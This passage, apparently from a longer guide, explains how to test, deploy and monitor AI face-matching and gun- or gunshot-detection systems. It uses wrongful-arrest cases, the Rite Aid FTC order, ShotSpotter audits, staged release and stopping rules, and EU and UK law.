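In a face search, the reviewer has hours or days instead of seconds, and can look for other evidence. Even so, police have arrested people based on little more than a resemblance.

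Jalil Richardson spent 86 days in jail over a stolen car sold in Jacksonville, Florida, in April 2025. Software had flagged him as an "85 percent match" to a man on surveillance video, which is a similarity score, not the probability that he was the same man. He lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work during the sale, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

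The same sheriff's office had run the search that led to the arrest of Robert Dillon, whom police in nearby Jacksonville Beach accused of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away, but they relied on the match to dismiss his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (which calls him Richard). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued on his behalf in June 2026. Angela Lipps, a grandmother, spent more than five months in jail over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, before bank records showed she had been at home in Tennessee.

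The ACLU has identified at least 15 people arrested since 2019 after false face recognition matches. This count can't give an error rate, because nobody has published the number of arrests that began with a face search. The known cases may also be the ones where the match was easiest to disprove. An innocent person who lived near the crime and was home alone would have had no time card to prove they were somewhere else.

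The Jacksonville sheriff's office called face recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox" and said it was wrong to assume that the technology had been the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest. Sheriff T.K. Waters had said of Dillon's case that if anyone offered a match as their grounds for arrest, he would throw them out of his office. But the only other investigative step Reason could identify in Richardson's case was a photo line-up shown to the witness and his brother.

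### How a line-up repeats the software's mistake

In a photo line-up, a witness looks at a picture of the suspect among pictures of people known to be innocent, called fillers. If the witness picks out the suspect, police normally treat the identification as independent support for their case.

After a face search, a witness's choice from a line-up is no longer independent support for the match. The software has searched a large database for the person who looks most like the culprit, so if that person is innocent, he is an unusually good look-alike. The police then choose fillers who resemble the suspect, not the culprit, as the ACLU points out in Dillon's lawsuit. The innocent man may therefore look more like the person the witness remembers than anyone else in the line-up, and an honest witness may well choose him.

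A witness's identification can be much weaker evidence when a face search found the suspect. As an invented example, suppose the police think a suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If the police found the suspect some other way, such as through a fingerprint, the witness might pick an innocent suspect 5% of the time. An identification would then raise the chance of guilt to 92%. If a face search found the suspect, the witness might pick an innocent look-alike 40% of the time, and an identification would raise the chance of guilt only to 60%. A second witness, such as the brother in Richardson's case, adds little if the same resemblance misleads both.

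Police could choose the fillers from the search's other close matches, so that everyone in the line-up resembles the culprit. But witnesses would then find it harder to pick out a guilty suspect as well as an innocent one. It is safer to look first for evidence unrelated to the face, such as work records, phone locations or bank transactions.

### The Kentucky ruling

On 6 November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime. The case, *Osorio v. Kilmer*, concerns Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

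The judge ruled early in the case, refusing detective Ryan Kilmer's request to dismiss the lawsuit. At that point, a court generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. The judge also found that Kilmer does not at this stage have qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued unless they broke clearly established law. No court has found that Kilmer did what the complaint alleges, and he denies wrongdoing. The ruling also doesn't bind other judges, because it comes from a single trial court.

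Osorio's case shows how a written rule can fail. The complaint says that the Florence Police Department already treated facial recognition matches only as leads and did not allow them to establish identity on their own. The judge saw good reason to believe that the detective would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. A force can check its practice by sampling past arrests that began with a match and counting how many files contained evidence of identity that didn't depend on the face. It should also check whether officers told the judge about the search in each warrant application.

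### Experiments on deference and rare targets

People who see a computer's answer tend to shift their own towards it. In 2018, the psychologists Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann asked people to compare pairs of faces that already carried a label saying whether they matched. Most labels were right, but people were less accurate on the pairs with wrong labels. John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin found a similar effect in 2020, whether participants believed the label came from a person or a computer. The labels changed how much similarity people required before calling two faces a match, but did not make them worse at telling faces apart.

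In the two-stage model, a "match" label therefore raises both *a* and *c*, meaning that reviewers who see the label accept more correct alerts and more false ones. Showing a confidence score may add to this effect. The Kenwood alert carried a 90% rating, according to the complaint, though fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded in that county needed the police. A buyer can measure the score's effect by showing it to half the reviewers and hiding it from the other half.

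Reviewers also tend to miss things they rarely see. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search simulated X-rays of baggage for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A test in which half the alerts show real guns could therefore make school reviewers look much better than they would be at work.

In live face matching, the false alert can be the rare event. Essex Police had four false alerts out of 354, and its officers might reasonably come to expect every match to be right. Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger found in 2014 that people missed mismatched faces more often when mismatches made up 10% of the pairs than when they made up half. For such a force, *c* could rise as the software improves, which would cancel part of the benefit.

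Laboratory results may not transfer directly to gun detection. A volunteer who misses a tool in a picture suffers no consequences, but people may die if a reviewer dismisses a real gun. Chad Marlow of the ACLU told The Washington Post that a person who hears that seconds are critical will "err on the side of saying it's a weapon". The cases in Florida and Texas fit his view, but a reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of alerts about umbrellas may lean towards dismissing the next alert too. A buyer can find out which tendency is stronger only by testing the reviewers.

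### Planting true and false alerts

Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. A school district or police force can do the same with alerts. Staff should know that some alerts are tests, but not which ones.

Testers must plant only alerts that the software itself raised. For gun detection, they can get correct alerts by staging walks with a replica gun, and include some alerts that barely passed the threshold. False alerts can come from the site's past errors, once somebody has confirmed that there was no gun. For face matching, testers can search for volunteers in a database that doesn't contain them and use the highest-scoring strangers as false alerts.

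The planted alerts should arrive on the same screens and phones as real ones, during both busy and quiet hours. The testers should record how long each decision takes, and can also vary what reviewers see. The results below are invented, and the last column assumes that the software raises 19 false alerts a day.

| What the reviewer gets | Real guns accepted | False alerts accepted | False alerts reaching police per day |
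|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One still picture and 5 seconds | 57 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 7.6 |
| A short clip and 30 seconds | 56 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 1.9 |

The difference in guns accepted could easily be chance, but the clip clearly removes most of the false alerts. Reviewing the clip takes 25 seconds longer, though, and the Antioch attacker fired ten shots in 17 seconds. A school might lock its doors on the quick decision and send for armed officers only after the slower one. Pupils would still go through needless lockdowns, but fewer of them would face drawn guns.

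Planting guns often would make the reviewers more alert than usual. If 12 alerts a day reach the Baltimore County schools after monitors have removed 96%, the monitors see about 300 a day from that county. Testers could plant three guns a day, about 1% of the total, and have 60 results in 20 days. The district's own team sees far fewer alerts, and at one planted gun a week it would need more than a year to collect 60 results. It may have to test staff in separate drills instead and treat the results as optimistic.

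No planted alert should be able to reach an officer who doesn't know about the test. The software should hold the alert back once the reviewer has decided, and the police dispatcher should have a way to recognise it if somebody reports it by phone instead.

The cancellation needs its own drill. After warning the police, testers can send an alert to everyone on the normal list, cancel it two minutes later, and ask each person after ten minutes whether the threat is still active. Some recipients should first open the alert on a phone and zoom in on the picture, as the principal did at Kenwood. Outside a drill, anyone who answers yes might send armed officers to the school.

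## Deciding on deployment and watching the system in use

After testing, somebody has to decide whether to deploy the system, and the results are usually mixed. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish a test, which produces observations, from an audit, which judges whether those observations are enough to support a claim. A buyer can make that judgement using a table with one row for each written requirement, so that a good result on one requirement doesn't hide a bad result on another.

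### The decision table

The table continues the shopping-street example, in which a force wants to compare 10,000 passers-by a day with a watchlist of 1,800 images. All the results are invented, and the brackets show 95% confidence limits.

| Requirement | Test | Result | Remaining gap | Who accepts the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds at least 85% of volunteers in daylight | Site trial, 200 people, one walk each | 182 found, or 91% (86% to 94%) | No walks in rain | Senior officer, for dry days only |
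| Finds at least 85% of volunteers at dusk | Site trial, 100 people, one walk each | 62 found, or 62% (52% to 71%) | Failed | Nobody, so no use at dusk |
| At most 1 false alert per 20,000 passers-by | 12 days with a list of 1,800 people known to be elsewhere | 1 in 120,000 (at most 1 in 25,000) | Regular passers-by counted many times | Senior officer |
| The same limit for each of six groups | Recorded-data test, 600 people per group | No false alerts (at most 1 in 20,000) | Scaled down from a list of 180,000 | Senior officer |
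| Reviewers reject at least 80% of false alerts | None | Untested | Unknown | Nobody, so test before use |

The force could respond to the failure at dusk by using the system only in daylight, adding lights or lowering the threshold. If it lowers the threshold, it will need to test the two rows on false alerts again, because those results apply only to the old setting. It can test its reviewers, the row still untested, by planting test alerts among the real ones before any officer acts on a match. Until then, it shouldn't assume the reviewers are either good or bad.

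The last column matters because people tend to forget a gap that nobody has accepted once the system is running. The College of Policing wants forces to report detection and false alert rates to a named senior owner. That person should have the power to switch the system off and should not have run the tests. In Essex, Jennings is an authorising officer for live face matching and also wrote and owns the assessment of its effects on different groups. The force also took outside scientific advice, but a separate owner would have given the public more reason to believe that somebody had challenged the conclusions.

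### Staged release and stopping rules

A system can be deployed in stages, with more evidence required at each one. In the first stage, it runs on site but nobody acts on its alerts. The force in the example measured its false alert rate this way. Everyone on the list was known to be elsewhere, so officers knew every alert was false without having to stop anyone.

A school can't reasonably ignore a picture of a gunman during such a run. It can leave automatic lockdowns switched off and send the alerts to one trained reviewer, who calls the police only if a gun is clearly visible.

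The second stage is limited use. The force might run the cameras on one street, on dry days, with a list of people wanted for violent offences, and require officers to check identity before doing anything else. Police in Denver similarly limit their response to gunshot alerts. According to Denver7's *Denver leaders are deciding the future of gunshot detection technology*, they respond only if the sensors pick up at least three shots, somebody calls 911, or the sound comes from a known trouble spot. This avoids wasted trips, but officers won't respond to a single shot outside those spots if nobody calls 911.

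Full use comes third, and covers only the conditions in which the system has passed.

The force should write its stopping rules before the first stage, when nobody has arrests to defend. Suppose it pauses the system at the sixth false alert in a ten-day period. On this street, a system exactly at the limit of 1 in 20,000 would average five false alerts in ten days. A system with half the limit's rate would trigger a pause in about 4% of periods, and one with twice the limit's rate in 93%. Over a year, even the better system would have a 79% chance of at least one needless pause (author's calculations). A pause should therefore start a short investigation and not automatically end the project.

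The force should also suspend the system after certain single events, such as a wrongful arrest following an alert, or armed police responding to an alert that had been cancelled. Before restarting the system, the force should reproduce the fault and show that the repair prevents it.

### Changes that require a new test

Each result in the decision table belongs to one version of the software, one threshold, one set of cameras and one kind of watchlist.

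| Change | What can go wrong | Smallest useful retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Scores shift, so the old threshold no longer fits | Recorded-data test with results by group, then volunteers on site |
| Lower threshold | More false alerts, perhaps mainly in one group | Recount from saved scores, then a run without acting on alerts |
| Higher threshold | More misses | Recount from the volunteers' saved scores |
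| New camera, lens or position | Faces become smaller, darker or hidden | Volunteers walking past that camera |
| Longer or different watchlist | More passers-by resemble someone on it | New list run against recordings of people who are not on it |

Lengthening the watchlist can do harm that doesn't show up in precision. If the force went from 1,800 images to 18,000, false alerts on this street would rise from one every two days to about five a day. If the added people were as likely to walk past as those already listed, correct alerts would also rise tenfold and precision would stay the same, but officers would wrongly stop ten times as many people. If the added people lived in another county and rarely walked past, precision would fall too.

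A buyer can retest a system after a change only if it knows about the change. When Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners to review their requirements for robustness audits, the only requirement the practitioners added concerned outside components and suppliers. A contract can forbid automatic updates and require the supplier to describe each change in advance.

### Monitoring for misses and drift

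Because misses leave no record, monitoring has to look for them.

The most direct check is to have known volunteers walk past the cameras repeatedly. Suppose 20 volunteers do this each month, and the force pauses the system if it misses six or more of them. A system that still finds 91% of people would be paused in fewer than 1% of months. If detection had dropped to about half, the rate measured in Chelmsford, the system would be paused in 98% of months. A drop to 80% is harder to notice because it would trigger a pause in only about 20% of months, so the force should also add up the results over several months (author's calculations).

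Auditors can also examine material that raised no alert, but a random sample is a poor way to find rare targets. If five wanted people are among 10,000 passers-by and the system misses one in ten, a random check of 500 faces has only about a 2.5% chance of including a missed person. Auditors will find more if they concentrate on material that scored just below the alert threshold and take a smaller random sample from the rest. They then have to weight what they find by the share of material they checked in each group, so two missed guns in a tenth of the near-threshold clips suggest about 20 in all of them.

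Staff should count errors separately for each group. One force may have only a handful of false alerts in a year, so forces that use the same software version at the same threshold can pool their counts.

Drift checks track figures that can be measured without knowing the correct answers, such as the number of faces detected per hour, the share that the software rejects as too small, and the spread of scores. A sudden fall in the number of faces may be due to a dirty lens or to fewer people being out in the rain. Staff can use these figures to decide when to send the volunteers out, but not to determine whether detection has changed.

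### The Rite Aid case

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face matching in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC (2023) alleged in a court complaint that the company had skipped almost every step of testing and monitoring. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

According to the complaint, Rite Aid never asked its first supplier whether anyone had tested the software, and it signed a contract in which the supplier disclaimed all responsibility for accuracy. It ran a pilot in a few shops but did not measure the false alert rate. It then changed suppliers and again obtained no test results. Staff acting on false alerts searched people, including an 11-year-old girl.

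The second system let staff mark an alert as a "Bad Match", and company policy required them to record an outcome for every alert. Between December 2019 and July 2020, they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. An error rate calculated from the remaining third would be unreliable, because staff may have been more likely to record some outcomes than others.

Simple checks would have exposed the worst faults. One picture added in the Bronx in May 2020 set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of the company's total for that period. Over 99% of these alerts came from shops in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of them, and every recorded outcome was a bad match. More than 2,000 other alerts placed someone in distant cities within an implausibly short time. A computer can search for such journeys every night without help from staff.

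The FTC also looked for bias without knowing anyone's ethnicity, by comparing shops in different neighbourhoods. It found that low scores were significantly more common among alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. A shop's customers don't always have the same ethnic mix as its neighbourhood, so this is only a warning sign, but Rite Aid could have made the same comparison from its own records.

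The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years. Several of its conditions for any later biometric surveillance would suit other buyers:

- Test the system before use and at least once a year, in conditions that closely match real ones.
- Record for every alert whether it was wrong and what staff did about it.
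- Review the watchlist at least monthly, and remove any picture linked to two or more errors.
- Stop using the system if reliable scientific evidence does not show that its results are likely to be accurate.

The rule on pictures would have removed the Bronx image at the first monthly review if someone had counted the bad matches. The order sets no maximum error rate, so a company that follows it still has to choose one.

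### When nobody can confirm an alert

A gunshot alert is harder to check than a customer's identity is for a shop assistant, because police who reach an empty street minutes after a loud bang often can't tell whether it was a gun. The accuracy of gunshot detection is therefore still disputed after more than a decade of use.

In New York, ShotSpotter's microphones pick up loud sounds, and the company's reviewers alert police to those they judge to be gunfire. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in 2024, covers 940 alerts from June 2023. Police confirmed 122 as shootings, decided that 47 were something else, such as firecrackers, and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings.

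Bratton, Morial and Clark (2024), three leaders of SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, objected to the audit in *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter*. They rightly argue that a lack of evidence on the street doesn't make an alert false, because people who fire guns leave and sometimes pick up the shell casings. The New York City Comptroller's later press release, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), overstates the case against ShotSpotter. It quotes Lander attributing nearly 87% of alerts to backfiring cars and other loud noises, but the audit supports that for only 5%.

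But the unsettled alerts don't count in the company's favour either. Bratton and colleagues cite an outside review that put ShotSpotter's accuracy above 97%. New York's figure is 95% if only the 47 alerts that police found to be false count as errors, but 13% if only confirmed shootings count as correct. The same calculation gives a much narrower range for San Jose, California, which tested a system from Flock Safety. Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot-Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024) gives the city's results before and after Flock recalibrated its sensors.

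| City and period | Confirmed | Found false | Unsettled | Possible precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New York, June 2023 | 13% | 5% | 82% | 13% to 95% |
| San Jose, first four months of 2023 trial | 50% | 34% | 16% | 50% to 66% |
| San Jose, after July 2023 | 81% | 7% | 12% | 81% to 93% |

The author calculated the last column, which assumes that police classified the settled alerts correctly. In New York, a 911 call about a shooting was enough to confirm an alert, but callers can mistake fireworks for gunshots, as the sensors can. Some cities may also have searched for evidence more carefully than others, so the table doesn't show that Flock's product is better. Recalibration clearly improved precision in San Jose, but it may also have made the sensors miss more shots.

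New York's contract had a worse problem. It required a score of at least 90%, calculated as:

score = alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

False alerts raise this score. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 confirmed shootings and wrongly dismissed five, for a score of 78%. Another 165 alerts, all set off by fireworks, would have raised the score to 90% even if the system had detected no more shootings. In the months the auditors sampled, confirmed shootings made up at most 20% of alerts citywide. If the share in Manhattan that February was 20%, the system caught 21 of 51 confirmed shootings, or 41% (author's calculations).

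Misses are also hard to count, because police usually learn of them from a 911 call or a patrol. A study of Detroit found that ShotSpotter deterred people from reporting gunshots, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026). If New Yorkers also called less often because they expected the sensors to detect the shots, police would learn of fewer misses and the contract score would rise.

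The audit does contain evidence of a benefit. Nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, so without ShotSpotter police might never have heard of them. Officers spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they did not confirm as shootings, or about 13 hours for each of those 33 shootings, and twice that if they went in pairs. Officers reached ShotSpotter alerts 1 minute 38 seconds faster than 911 reports of outdoor shots. The police department says the true advantage is larger because callers hesitate before phoning, but the comparison also leaves out the average of 43 seconds between the shot and the alert.

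Later figures from other cities mostly count what police found after an alert. In *Denver's ShotSpotter gunshot detection system contract set to expire* (2026), CBS News reports 25,217 alerts since 2020, with shell casings found for 6,672 of them, or 26%. The share of alerts that were real gunshots is probably higher, because revolvers leave no casings and Denver's police don't answer every alert. In *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech*, Ramjee and Wong (2026) count 5,853 alerts up to November 2022. Police recovered a gun after 13.6% of them and made an arrest after two alerts. Their study, still under peer review when they described it, found no measurable effect on response times. Detroit's police chief credits the system with far more arrests, but Ramjee and Wong note that he has given both 78 and 256 as the number for 2025, and neither figure measures how many alerts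 were real gunshots.

A city can avoid the problem of confirming whether shots were fired by staging the sounds itself. Police can fire into a bullet trap at recorded times and places, set off fireworks at others, and count the alerts. The company's reviewers should not know when the tests will take place. Such a test would measure misses and false alerts directly, though only for the guns, fireworks and streets included.

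### Duties in the EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those for biometric identification. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, summarise the requirements, which range from risk management and record-keeping to human oversight. These are the ones closest to testing and monitoring:

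| Subject | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | An "appropriate" level throughout the system's life, with accuracy figures in the instructions | The minimum detection rate and maximum false alert rate |
| Human oversight | People who can understand, override and stop the system; for remote biometric identification, usually two who separately confirm a match | How well those people must perform |
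| Monitoring | The supplier collects performance data after sale, and the user watches the system and reports serious incidents | How often to test, and with how many known targets |

A buyer still has to test those two people, and national law can exempt police from the two-person rule. Owotogbe and colleagues note that suppliers who breach their duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

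The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists directly, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by safety law. The Act's list does not name gun detection, so a detector that never identifies anyone may not be subject to these duties. The Act separately bans police from using live face matching in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a listed serious crime.

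The UK has no equivalent general law on AI. Police rely on data protection, human rights and equality law, and on guidance from the College of Policing. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face matching unlawfully, partly because the force had never checked for itself whether the software was biased. British forces therefore have a duty to look for evidence of bias, but no law specifies what test to run or what result is good enough. The law that the Home Office has announced could fill that gap if it requires a test and sets a minimum size for it.

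### What technical standards specify

Technical standards describe how to carry out and report a test. They generally leave the pass mark to the buyer.

| Subject | Standard | What it covers | What the buyer must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric testing | ISO/IEC 19795 | Test design, error rates and reporting, with a part on differences between groups | Acceptable error rates, threshold and watchlist |
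| Video analytics | IEC 62676, part 6 | Performance testing and grading | Whether the test scenes resemble the site |
| Neural-network robustness | ISO/IEC 24029 | An overview of ways to assess robustness, and a method for using mathematical proofs | Which changes to test, how severe, and the lowest acceptable performance |

Biometric testers also use a "rule of 30". To be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one, a tester needs to observe at least 30 errors. At 1 false alert per 20,000 people, that would take 600,000 passers-by, or 60 days on the shopping street. A buyer who only needs to know that the rate is below the limit can stop testing much sooner.

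A list of standards is weak evidence unless each one fits the product. Jennings cites a set of algorithm tests from the standards body BSI that covers bias, neural-network robustness and machine-learning assessment. The list also includes a standard on preparing medical images for 3D printing, which has no obvious relevance to finding wanted people in Southend. A buyer should ask why each standard was included and what the results were.

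### Whether full validation takes too long

People who run these systems object that the public is unprotected during testing. New York's police rejected the City Comptroller's advice to evaluate ShotSpotter more thoroughly before renewing the contract. They said that going without ShotSpotter "may endanger the public" and that there was no time for an evaluation. The Comptroller replied that almost six months remained.

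Delaying deployment can do harm. If five wanted people passed along the shopping street each day and the system found 91% of them, about 55 correct alerts would go unused during the 12-day run without action. Some of those people might hurt someone before the police found them another way. Testing every kind of weather, crowd and disguise first could take a year or more.

A force can start with limited use, matched to the evidence it has. After the daylight trial and a test of its reviewers, the force in the example could start looking for a few dangerous people on dry days while it studied the failure at dusk. This works only if a wrong alert does little harm during the limited stage, so running a system on fewer days wouldn't make it safe if a wrong alert could trigger an armed response to a school.

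Limited use can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Buchanan (2026) reports in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* that Phoenix renewed a $6 million gunshot detection contract in December 2026, although little data shows that the technology works. A buyer can guard against this by giving each stage an expiry date, after which the system switches off unless the buyer has received the missing test results.
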